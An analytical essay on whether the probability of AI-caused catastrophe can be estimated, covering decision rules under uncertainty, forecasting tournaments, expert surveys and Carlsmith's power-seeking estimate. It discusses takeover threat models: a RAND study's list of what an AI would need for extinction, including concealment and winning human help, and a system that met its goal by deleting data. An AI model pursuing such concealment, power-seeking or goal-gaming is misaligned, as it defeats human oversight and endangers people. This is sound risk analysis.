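# Deciding what to do about AI catastrophe when its probability is said to be unknowable

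## What it means to call the risk unknowable

An existential catastrophe is an event that kills every human being or permanently and drastically reduces humanity's potential. Many people who study artificial intelligence, and some who build it, think that AI could cause one. A person's estimate of the probability is nicknamed p(doom), short for "probability of doom", and the subject entered the general news in September 2026. As NDTV Profit reported in *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026), the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic on 8 September and said that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend), replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance above 10 per cent within ten years.

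The standard reply to such figures is that nobody can know. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on machine learning, told the BBC that 10 per cent seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" and added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible one (NDTV, *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*). In *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), the economist Tim Harford picked up on Hinton's admission and asked what a sensible estimate would look like. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz writes more bluntly that predictions of AI catastrophe are "all over the place because we are clueless" (The Irish Times, *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030*, 2026).

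People who accept this premise draw opposite conclusions from it. The economist Tyler Cowen, in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), recommends going ahead with AI despite radical uncertainty. The legal scholars Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), begin from the lack of any scientific consensus on the probability and conclude that states have a duty to regulate. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that states set conservative limits and stop before anyone trains a dangerous system, on the ground that no reliable method exists for predicting when dangerous capabilities will appear. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), reject restrictions on AI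 development but want governments to adopt policies that suit a range of risk levels and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Hinton used a rough number anyway and called for caution.

Each of these arguments needs more than the premise that the risk is unknowable, and speakers complicate matters by using "unknowable" in different senses.

People who discuss AI catastrophe do not all mean the same thing by it. Most discussion is about loss of control or misuse. In a loss of control, AI systems act against human interests and people can no longer correct or stop them. In misuse, people deliberately use AI to cause mass harm. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how to analyse the dangers of the most advanced AI, covers both systems that act unpredictably outside human oversight and malicious people who use AI to design biological or cyber weapons they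 could not design themselves. The two can overlap, since an AI system that had escaped control might use the same weapons. According to The Free Press Journal's *Could AI Wipe Out Humanity?*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh thinks a slower route is the most probable, in which job losses, misinformation and political polarisation lead humanity to bring about its own downfall.

People know more about some of these cases than others. Researchers can use some existing biology to reason about engineered pandemics. Walsh, for example, points out that highly transmissible viruses tend to be less lethal. They have no comparable record for a machine that outperforms people in every domain, because nobody has observed one yet.

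### From risk to ignorance

The vocabulary for degrees of not knowing goes back to *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), by the American economist Frank Knight. Knight complained that economists used the word "risk" for both measurable and unmeasurable chances. He kept "risk" for the measurable kind and called the rest "uncertainty". He drew this distinction to explain profit. A champagne maker loses a steady share of bottles to bursting and can count the loss as a cost, like labour. An insurer who covers many buildings can do the same with fire, although no one can tell which building will burn. Knight argued that under perfect competition only unmeasurable hazards leave room for profit, because everyone can plan for the measurable ones.

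In a later chapter of *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight traced the difference to the way people arrive at a probability. One can calculate it for a roll of a fair die, or find it for fires by counting past cases. Sometimes one can do neither, because there is no valid basis for grouping the case at hand with others. Knight's example is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge the works, who can only make an estimate because there are too few sufficiently similar decisions to tabulate.

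Knight added two qualifications that matter for AI. First, he held that uniqueness is a matter of degree, since nothing is wholly unlike everything else and one can always form a class of similar cases by using a looser standard of similarity. Second, the manufacturer does make an estimate and judges how far to trust it, and what he does depends as much on that confidence as on the estimate.

John Maynard Keynes (1937), in his article *The General Theory of Employment*, ranked examples by how uncertain they were. Roulette is not uncertain in his sense, life expectancy is slightly uncertain, and the weather is moderately so. His most uncertain examples were the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years on and the obsolescence of a new invention. About these, he wrote, "We simply do not know." The war began little more than two and a half years later, which shows that an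 event without a calculable probability is not necessarily remote.

Later work has divided the territory more finely, into four conditions.

| Condition | Possible outcomes | Probabilities | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk (in the technical sense) | Known | Known | Throws of a fair die |
| Bounded uncertainty | Known | Known only to lie within a range | A hazard that kills somewhere between 1 in 40,000 and 1 in 20,000 of the people exposed to it |
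| Knightian uncertainty | Known | Unknown | A draw from an urn that holds red and black balls in unknown proportions |
| Ignorance | Not all known | Unknown | The harms of an invention, some of which nobody has thought of |

The boundaries between risk, uncertainty and ignorance are not sharp. A probability known to lie between 1.99 and 2 per cent can be treated as risk for all practical purposes, while one that could lie anywhere from 1 to 99 per cent is little more useful than having no probability at all. A wide range can still be enough to settle a decision. If a safeguard costs $10 million and its benefits are worth between $20 million and $1 billion, it is worth buying, and a more precise estimate would not change that. "Deep uncertainty" covers Knightian uncertainty, wide bounded uncertainty and ignorance, as well as disputes in which the parties cannot agree on a model of how the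 world works.

### Where the speakers place AI

Few of those who call the risk of AI catastrophe unknowable say which of these conditions they mean, and some also make claims about how likely it is. Hinton says that nobody knows how to estimate the risk, but NDTV also quotes him as saying that it would be "very foolish" to put it as low as 1 per cent, which amounts to claiming bounded uncertainty with a floor. Véliz calls everyone clueless, but she thinks that one group of forecasters with good track records, whose estimates were low, is probably closer to the truth than its more alarmed rivals. Druzin and colleagues write that experts generally agree the risk is above zero, which is a very weak bound because it excludes only zero itself.

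Hegemon's *We're all going to die?*, a political scientist's 2026 newsletter essay, takes a purer Knightian position. It defines risk as a known distribution and argues that there are no past cases from which to build one for existential threats. It accepts percentages as reports of how confident a person feels, provided that nobody reads them like lottery odds.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a different claim, and a less sweeping one than their title might suggest. Their view is better described as "unjustified so far" than as "unknowable". They argue that existing estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe lack any grounding that a government could explain to the people whose freedom it proposes to limit, but they do not object in principle to putting a probability on a unique event. When they republished the essay in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable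 to inform policy*, they judged the newer estimates no more rigorous than the old. They concede that this could change in theory, but they do not expect it to.

The view at the bottom of the scale comes from Carpenter and colleagues, who argue that AI goes beyond Knightian uncertainty because analysts cannot even list the harms. They compare it with medicine. A regulator who suspects that a new drug injures the liver knows what liver injury is and roughly how serious it is, but not how often the drug causes it. Medicine needed more than a century to develop the shared vocabulary, diagnostic tools and reporting systems that make such harms countable. For advanced AI, much of the list of harms is missing, and analysts cannot assign a probability to a harm they have not identified.

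Carpenter and colleagues think progress is possible. They propose that teams write detailed catastrophe scenarios and that insurance underwriters estimate the probability and losses of each, so that gradually fewer harms remain unimagined. American terrorism insurance offers a precedent. In 2024 a federal programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from a radioactive car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, an attack that has never happened.

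Walsh discusses a kind of ignorance that is harder to remedy. If predicting a superintelligent machine would itself take superhuman intelligence, people are like a dog trying to understand nuclear war, and no number of scenario teams would help. Walsh reassures readers about the timing, since he thinks such machines are still some way off.

Both versions can be answered, because whether one can list every outcome depends on how finely one describes them. Either AI causes an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years or it does not, and those two outcomes cover every possibility, even if many routes to the first are unimagined. The point about missing harms therefore matters a great deal to an insurer who has to price them one at a time, but less to someone asking only whether to go ahead.

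Descriptions can also be too coarse to guide a decision. Harford gives an example from the scenario planner Kees van der Heijden, in which the strategists of a large mainframe manufacturer carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. Their figures might have been accurate and still useless to the company, because they had not seriously asked whether that power would be in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. Similarly, someone who knows only that AI may or may not end in catastrophe has covered every possibility but can't tell which safeguard to build.

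### The decision table

Even a coarse list of possibilities is enough to set up a decision table. Each row is an option open to the chooser, and each column is a possible state of the world, which the chooser cannot control and does not yet know. Each cell holds the value of the result of taking that option in that state. The columns must cover every case without overlapping, and the choice of row must not change which state is the actual one.

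That last condition needs care with AI, because precautions are supposed to make a catastrophe less likely. "AI is dangerous" therefore has to mean something that is true whatever people decide, such as "unrestricted development would end in disaster", rather than "a catastrophe will happen". The benefit of precautions then appears in the cells. A p(doom) figure usually mixes how dangerous the technology is with how well people are likely to respond. A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gave the example of an approaching asteroid. If humanity were certain to deflect it, the probability of extinction would be about zero, but it would be a bad mistake to infer that nobody need deflect it.

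A small example has three options. Proceed means developing AI without restriction. Staged means advancing in steps, each of which requires passing tests. Halt means stopping development.

| Option | AI is benign | AI is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | −1000 |
| Staged | 70 | −50 |
| Halt | 0 | 0 |

The numbers are illustrative and nobody has measured them, and the unit is arbitrary. Halt is set at zero. If AI is benign, unrestricted development brings the full benefit of 100, and testing and delay reduce that by 30. If AI is dangerous, Proceed does ten times as much harm as the benefit it could have brought, while Staged prevents most of the harm but still does some.

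Nearly every number in the table is debatable. Someone who counts all the future generations that extinction would prevent will find −1000 far too small. Halt gets zero in both columns on the assumption that stopping is safe, but someone who thinks a halt has its own dangers would enter negative numbers. Still, the table shows why the real choice is hard, since no option does better than another in both columns. Proceed is best if AI is benign, and Halt is best if it is dangerous. Staged comes second either way, so the case for it requires a way to compare a modest loss in one column with a large one in the other.

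The best-known means is expected value: the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Take a bet that pays $10 with a probability of one quarter and otherwise loses $2. Its expected value is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × (−2) = 1, so a person who took it many times would gain about a dollar a time on average. For the options above, with p as the probability that AI is dangerous,

expected value = p × (value if dangerous) + (1 − p) × (value if benign).

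The formula needs a p, and p is exactly what the premise denies us. The rules that compete to fill the gap, or to do without it, are these:

- Expected value with a rough probability: settle on the most defensible p available and take the option with the highest expected value.
- The principle of insufficient reason: give equal probability to possibilities between which one has no reason to choose, then calculate as before.
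- Maximin: take the option whose worst outcome is least bad.
- Minimax regret: take the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is how much worse an option does, in a given state of the world, than the best option for that state.
- Robust decision making (RDM): test policies against many simulated futures and look for those that do acceptably in most of them.

Two broader principles in the debate also concern the burden of proof more than calculation. Under the precautionary principle, which is really a family of principles, lack of proof is no reason to delay protection against serious harm. The philosopher Max More's proactionary principle starts from the freedom to innovate and weighs the harms of restriction alongside the risks of technology.

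### What to believe and what to do

Some of these rules are about what to believe and others are about what to do, and arguments about AI often confuse the two. The principle of insufficient reason is primarily a rule about belief. It assigns a probability of one half to each of two possibilities when there is no evidence. Maximin is a rule for choosing an option without assigning any probabilities.

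Knight's urn example shows that how to act and what to believe are separate questions. A man knows that an urn holds red and black balls but has no idea how many of each. Knight thought that if the man has to bet, he must act as though the chances were even. That doesn't mean he should believe half the balls are red, because he has no more evidence for that than for any other proportion. A critic might add that if he were free to refuse the bet and could not afford to lose, refusing might also be reasonable.

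After writing "We simply do not know", Keynes added that practical people have to decide anyway, and that they do their best to overlook the awkward fact and behave as if they had a proper calculation of advantages and probabilities. He described this habit without much admiration. Whether it is a good habit when human survival is at stake is a question about how to act, and agreeing that the probability is unknown does not answer it. One person may sincerely believe that the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent and still refuse to decide by expected value, while another may hold no probability at all and choose without difficulty because one option looks tolerable whatever happens.

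## Whether the probability of AI catastrophe can be estimated at all

Before asking how to act without a probability, it makes sense to check whether one can be estimated. Narayanan and Kapoor make the most detailed case that it can't. In their view, a forecaster can justify a risk estimate to a sceptic only by induction from past cases, by deduction from a theory, or by asking the sceptic to trust their judgement. They argue that none of these works for AI catastrophe.

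### Past cases, theory and judgement

A car insurer reasons by induction from how often similar drivers have crashed. Statisticians call such a group of similar cases a reference class. Someone has to choose the class, but for cars the choice matters little, and Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that it might change the answer by 20 per cent. The choice matters more in politics. The psychologist Philip Tetlock pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For AI catastrophe, people have proposed animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it, which is where most of the uncertainty lies.

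Theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid destroy civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. They can also use physics and data from nuclear weapons tests to work out how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. There is no equivalent theory for AI. The nearest attempts assume that a machine as capable as a person would need about as much computation as a human brain. Even if that assumption were right, it would not show whether people could control the machine.

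The remaining option is to estimate the probability by judgement. The objection is that a forecaster who does this still lacks the cases or theory needed to support the estimate, and has only been excused from producing them. More modelling would not solve this problem, because a careful forecaster has to allow for the model being wrong, and no model can calculate the probability of its own error.

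This argument weakens the case for precise figures more than the case for estimating at all. Much sound judgement rests on loosely similar cases and partial theories that no insurer would use to set premiums. Whether such judgement is worth anything when applied to AI is partly an empirical question, and there is now some evidence on it.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on short-range questions, mostly about geopolitics and economics. The other 80 were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. Rose Hadshar, in an account written with the institute, describes a four-stage process in which participants worked in teams and refined their forecasts and written reasoning. The organisers gave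 prizes for good reasoning.

They also wanted to reward accuracy, but they couldn't wait until 2100 to pay forecasters, and no one would be alive to collect on a correct forecast of extinction. For the distant questions they therefore used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will answer. The idea is that people who don't know the true answer will aim for the one that careful colleagues would reach. An obvious weakness is that this also rewards knowing one's colleagues. Superforecasters did better than experts at it, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who often discuss forecasts with one another.

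The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent. A quarter of them said 0.25 per cent or less and a quarter said 12 per cent or more. The superforecasters' median was 0.38 per cent, and three quarters of them said 1 per cent or less. "Extinction" meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left alive, so these figures exclude other existential catastrophes, such as a future in which billions of people live under machines they cannot remove.

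Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that superforecasters and experts did not materially change each other's views in four months of discussion. Disagreement about when powerful AI would arrive explains only a little of the gap between them. After the tournament, the organisers asked some participants to assume that by 2070 AI could cheaply replace human labour or had changed the world just as much. The superforecasters who replied raised their median probability of extinction by 2100 from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and the experts raised theirs from 2 to 6 per cent. The gap shrank from about ninefold to sixfold.

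The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply to work through their dispute. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, while the sceptical group put it at 0.12 per cent. Many of their differences came from broad views of how the world works that had little to do with AI, rather than from a fact that one side could have looked up.

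### Who has been right so far

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 short-range questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts that year in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Participants had badly underestimated AI progress. AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and the experts 8.6 per cent. Across that result and three standard tests of language models, the superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and the experts 24.6 per cent.

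The rest of the results don't support the conclusion that the more worried group understood AI better and that its estimate of extinction deserves more trust. The resolved questions also covered weapons and clean energy, and over all the questions together the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in either group failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Participants with better short-range scores gave neither higher nor lower estimates of the long-term risks than those with worse scores. Véliz, like Narayanan and Kapoor, preferred the superforecasters' low figures because of their track record. These results remove much of that reason, but they give no comparable support to the high figures.

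Other forecasters did better on AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group whose median forecasts for tests related to AI research were mostly accurate. Three quarters of the group also gave more than a 10 per cent chance that machines surpassing people would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction. So people who fear catastrophe can predict near-term progress well, but predicting test scores is a different skill from predicting whether people will keep control of AI. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, that no forecasts of general AI have been resolved yet, so nobody's calibration can be checked against them. They add that people with similar training, working in the same organisation with the same data, often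 reach very different conclusions about the risk.

### What newer panels and surveys add

The largest survey of AI researchers predates these checks. Katja Grace and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), report answers 2,778 researchers gave in 2023. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust the survey partly because researchers who worry about AI may be more likely to reply. Grace defends the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) and attributes much of the criticism to misunderstandings.

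Newer figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that in May and June 2026 the panel's members estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. They gave separate estimates for a world in which AI remained a capable assistant in 2030 and for one in which it matched or surpassed the best people at both mental and physical work. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience at Harvard answered nearly the same question that Grace had used.

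| Who answered | What they estimated | Central figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% | Hadshar |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% | Hadshar |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, no date | 5% | Grace and colleagues |
| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is slow | AI-related death of more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 2% | Forecasting Research Institute |
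| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | AI-related death of more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 10% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Audience at a Harvard event | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, no date | About 50% | *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* |

Estimates of AI catastrophe do not all refer to the same outcome. A disaster that killed a tenth of all people might leave humanity's long-term prospects intact, and a peaceful but permanent loss of control might kill nobody. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Noetel, Williams and colleagues polled 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025 about 24 AI risks. The experts judged each risk more than 5 per cent likely to have catastrophic outcomes, but this does not give a probability of extinction.

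Estimates also depend heavily on who answers. People who come to a public event on AI risk are not a random sample, which probably explains much of the tenfold gap between the Harvard audience and the researchers. Selection may also work in the other direction. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety research were also the least worried. The survey alone cannot establish whether these experts are unaware of the danger or whether worried people are more likely to take up the subject.

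The most damaging evidence is that people's estimates depend on how the question is worded. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal cites a survey of college graduates that accompanied the tournament. Asked for a percentage, they gave a median of 2 per cent for extinction caused by AI by 2100. When the researchers asked for odds in the form "1 in X", and gave examples such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, the median fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times smaller. At least one of these answers must be wildly wrong, and most respondents evidently had no stable probability in mind.

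The wording of a question can also sway experts' estimates. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment in any way, and asked others about the same outcome arising from human inability to control AI. The second is one route to the first, so it cannot be more probable. Yet the median answer was 5 per cent for the broad question and 10 per cent for the narrow one. No individual gave contradictory answers, because nobody saw both versions, but a few extra words about losing control were enough to raise the median estimate.

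Even the people who run such panels can misread the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* at first presented 23 per cent as the expert panel's probability of rapid AI progress, although the members had been predicting one another's answers. The institute corrected the error after readers objected.

### Could a track record settle it?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no feasible track record would help us choose between forecasters whose estimates conflict. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event they forecast. F always states it. G does too, except that G says 1 per cent for anything less likely than that, whether the true probability is one in 200 or one in a million. They ask how many forecasts it would take for F, the better forecaster, to have a 95 per cent chance of the higher score.

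The number of forecasts needed depends on the scoring rule. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster earns the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. Under the Brier score, the penalty is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Narayanan and Kapoor find that it would take about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and about a trillion under the Brier score.

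These numbers come from a short calculation. Call G's floor ε (here 0.01), and suppose that the true probabilities of the events are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F and G then differ only on events whose true probability p is below ε, which make up a share ε of the total. On such an event, G's expected Brier penalty exceeds F's by (ε − p)², which averages ε²/3 as p runs from 0 to ε. Under the logarithmic score, G's expected shortfall is roughly p ln(p/ε) + ε − p, which averages ε/4. Since only a share ε of events produces any difference, F's average advantage per forecast is

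ε × ε/4 = ε²/4 under the logarithmic score, and

ε × ε²/3 = ε³/3 under the Brier score.

With ε at 0.01, these come to 0.000025 and 0.00000033. Luck easily hides advantages so small. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a score at about 0.1, so the difference between two average scores over N forecasts wobbles by about √(0.1/N). F's advantage becomes visible only when that wobble is smaller than the advantage itself:

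√(0.1/N) < ε²/4, which requires N > 1.6/ε⁴, and

√(0.1/N) < ε³/3, which requires N > 0.9/ε⁶.

For ε = 0.01 the thresholds are 160 million and 900 billion, roughly the hundred million and the trillion. The fourth and sixth powers appear because the advantage shrinks as ε² or ε³, and the number of trials needed to detect it grows as the inverse of its square.

The mathematics is right, but the result depends mostly on the assumption that F and G forecast different sets of events. Nearly all the noise therefore comes from ordinary events, for which their methods are identical. If both instead answered the same thousand questions, and every true probability lay between 0 and 1 per cent, about five of the events would happen. F's forecasts would add up to about five and G's to ten, and F would outscore G more than nine times in ten under either rule. Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion that systematic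 overestimation of rare events is "simply empirically undetectable" is therefore too strong. A general record of mixed forecasts would not reveal it, but a test designed to detect it could succeed with a thousand questions.

Such a test would still leave the harder problem. It could expose a habit of never going below 1 per cent, but a forecaster free of that habit might be quite wrong about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine an excellent election forecaster who announces that aliens will land within a year. The record with elections gives nobody a reason to expect aliens, and a fine record with rare floods or coups would be little better as a guide to superintelligent machines. (They also argue that scoring rules push estimates of rare events upwards, which is one of several claims about the direction of the error.)

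### Why put a number on a unique event?

Defenders of forecasting reply that people who refuse to give numbers still make estimates, only less openly. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that restrictions on AI development are "likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk). A reader of their essay asked how they could know this if forecasts of the risk are so unreliable. The question is fair, since "likely" expresses a probability without giving a number.

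Verbal estimates also hide disagreements. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor tell this story as evidence that numbers confuse people, and say they would want a figure about a thousand times lower before calling anyone a techno-optimist. But without her number, nobody would have noticed how differently she and they used the term.

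Numbers also make it possible to catch inconsistencies. Suppose someone puts the chance of AI catastrophe at one in a million and the chance of a huge AI-enabled cyberattack at 1 per cent, and says that such an attack would raise his estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand. These estimates are inconsistent, because the chance of a cyberattack followed by catastrophe is 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is already ten times his total. The mistake would go unnoticed if he had said only, "Catastrophe is very unlikely, though I'd worry more after a big attack."

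Finally, forecasters can revise a probability as evidence arrives. On the forecasting site Metaculus, users' combined estimate of the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34 per cent in mid-December 2021, 45 per cent in late January and 70 per cent on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February, after weeks in which commentators had confidently predicted both that it would and that it would not. The example shows that forecasts of a singular event can be useful, but it does not establish this for AI catastrophe, because the Russian build-up was visible to anyone and past wars provide a rough reference class.

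### Splitting the risk into parts

The legal scholar Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, responds to the reference-class objection by arguing that although extinction by AI may be unprecedented, its components have precedents. Machines are already more capable than people in some domains. Some existing systems have pursued the wrong goals, such as one that learned to sort data quickly by deleting it all. The effects of invasive animals and human beings on other species are evidence of what happens to a species that is displaced. Tokson argues that one can estimate the probability of each component and multiply these estimates to get a probability of extinction.

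A calculation by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which Hadshar cites, shows how this works in practice. Carlsmith gave a 65 per cent chance that by 2070 people would be able to build advanced AI systems that plan and act strategically, and 80 per cent that there would then be strong incentives to build and use them. He gave 40 per cent to the proposition that safe versions would be much harder to build than versions that seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to use, and 65 per cent that some systems in use would then seek power in ways that did enormous damage, of the order of a trillion dollars. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Multiplied, they give

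0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 = 0.135, or about 14 per cent.

His estimate for existential catastrophe, after allowing for the chance that the damage would stop short of that, was 5 per cent.

Splitting the estimate into steps lets a critic see which one to dispute, but errors multiply along with the probabilities. Lowering each of those four figures by 15 percentage points would reduce the product to 4 per cent, and raising each by 15 points would increase it to 33 per cent. The estimate can also go wrong if it treats linked steps as independent. titotal recalls that in 2015 the election analyst Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination, assuming he had an even chance of surviving each of six stages. Trump won, and a candidate strong enough to pass the early stages was more likely than Silver assumed to pass the later ones. Similarly, AI that had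 already defeated one safeguard might be better than average at defeating the next.

Another limit of Tokson's precedents is that they show each component is possible, and in some cases common, without supplying a frequency. We cannot infer from one AI system having deleted its data what fraction of far more capable systems would resist correction. Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in saying that the proposed reference classes are uninformative, since we would surely have less reason to worry if no machine had ever pursued the wrong goal. Still, evidence can raise or lower an estimate without establishing what its value should be.

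Tokson also appeals to authority, writing that a majority of AI experts in a recent survey gave a probability of 10 per cent or more to extinction or its functional equivalent. The survey only partly supports this. Grace and colleagues asked about such outcomes in four ways, and the share of researchers who answered 10 per cent or more ranged from 38 to 51 per cent. Only the wording about human inability to control AI produced a majority. In all four versions, a majority answered at least 5 per cent, which is still alarming but is half the figure Tokson relies on.

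### How far one part can be known

In 2025 a team at RAND studied whether an AI could exterminate humanity, setting aside whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. The team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and widely dispersed. They then tried to disprove it.

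The team could not find a way for nuclear war to cause extinction. Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the fires would put up less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and the fallout could not cover all of the world's farmland. The war would be cataclysmic, but some people would probably survive. Disease was a more plausible route. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species, but the team thought that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens with a lethality close to 100 per cent. The pathogens would still have to reach communities that had cut themselves off. The team also found a possible route through the climate. Carbon dioxide would not make the whole Earth uninhabitable, but industry can already produce far more potent greenhouse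 gases that last for centuries. A few hundred megatons of these would be enough, which is less than the mass of plastic the world makes in a year.

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI could not cause human extinction by accident. It would need four things: the aim of causing extinction, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to win human help and hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating after its human maintainers had died. They thought somebody could plausibly build such a system, perhaps unintentionally, but they did not estimate the probability.

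The study therefore shows quite precisely what current knowledge can and can't settle. Soot, fallout and greenhouse gases obey known physics, so the team could rule some possibilities out and others in. That physics doesn't help determine whether a future AI would have the four capabilities.

Critics at an organisation that works on existential risk object that the team asked too narrow a question. A machine much cleverer than its investigators might use methods other than the three they considered. More importantly, conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. When German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam in 1940, they killed about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. An AI that had taken control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any means and at any pace, or leave humanity alive but permanently powerless.

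The objection doesn't undermine the team's physical findings, because a surrender wouldn't increase the amount of farmland that nuclear fallout could cover. But it does show that those findings limit only the chance of rapid extermination by particular means. They don't limit the chance of an existential catastrophe, for which losing control might be enough. How easily people could lose control is also the component with the least evidence.

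### Which kind of "unknowable" is left

The claim that the probability of AI catastrophe is unknowable is false if it means that nobody can give reasons for an estimate. Carlsmith shows the steps behind his estimate, the RAND team's findings would change a reasonable person's view of some routes to extinction, and the expert panel's answers depend on the speed of AI progress in an understandable way. These constrain an estimate only weakly, but ignoring them would make it worse.

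The claim that the probability is unknowable is true if it means that informed people do not agree on a number, and that is unlikely to change soon. The tournament's participants argued for months, with rewards for persuading the other side, and still did not reach agreement. Their track records so far are no help in deciding which of them to believe.

A wide range is also a defensible description, as long as its ends are not mistaken for measured limits. The two groups in the institute's follow-up were at 0.12 and 20 per cent, a difference of more than 160 times, and the true probability may lie outside that range. Both ends are opinions, and the results of "1 in X" questions suggest that some opinions would change a lot if the question were asked differently. Someone who gives weight to considered judgement can treat the range as bounded uncertainty with imprecise limits. Someone who gives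 it no weight is left with Knightian uncertainty, but because of what they chose to count as evidence, not because they found that there was none.

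## The view that an unknowable risk is no reason to hold back

Someone who finds no usable probability in this evidence still has to choose between going ahead and holding back. The best-known argument for going ahead comes from Cowen (2023), who accepted that nobody can foresee what AI will do and concluded that "we should take the plunge". He also claims that every specific scenario is unlikely. The blogger Scott Alexander has attacked this claim about probability, but most of Cowen's practical argument can stand without it.

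### The end of the quiet period

Cowen points out that nobody at the beginning of printing had any real idea of the changes it would bring, and that the same was true of fossil fuels. People can imperfectly predict the short-term effects of a radical technology, but they are bad at predicting anything further off. The press made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible. It also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao, and Cowen is willing to count the wars of religion among its harms. Even so, he thinks that anyone replaying history would choose the press without hesitation. A rule that people must first foresee the consequences would have stopped them from adopting it.

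The obvious objection is that nobody would board a plane with radical uncertainty about whether it could land. Cowen answers that staying on the ground is not an option. He argues that most of living memory has been unusual for Americans, because their country's dominance in much of the world kept them fairly safe and technology did not change radically. AI is now bringing radical change, and events in Ukraine and Taiwan may end that dominance. Since no "ongoing stasis" is available, he prefers to ask whether people will at least get some benefit from the upheaval.

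He thinks they will. AI would make intelligence widely available and could help with other existential risks. It might also prolong American dominance, since Americans lead the field, whereas waiting might produce a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem. He saw no prospect of an international agreement, because governments could not even revive the World Trade Organization or stop the war in Ukraine. He still supports work on alignment and has funded some of it through Emergent Ventures, his grant programme.

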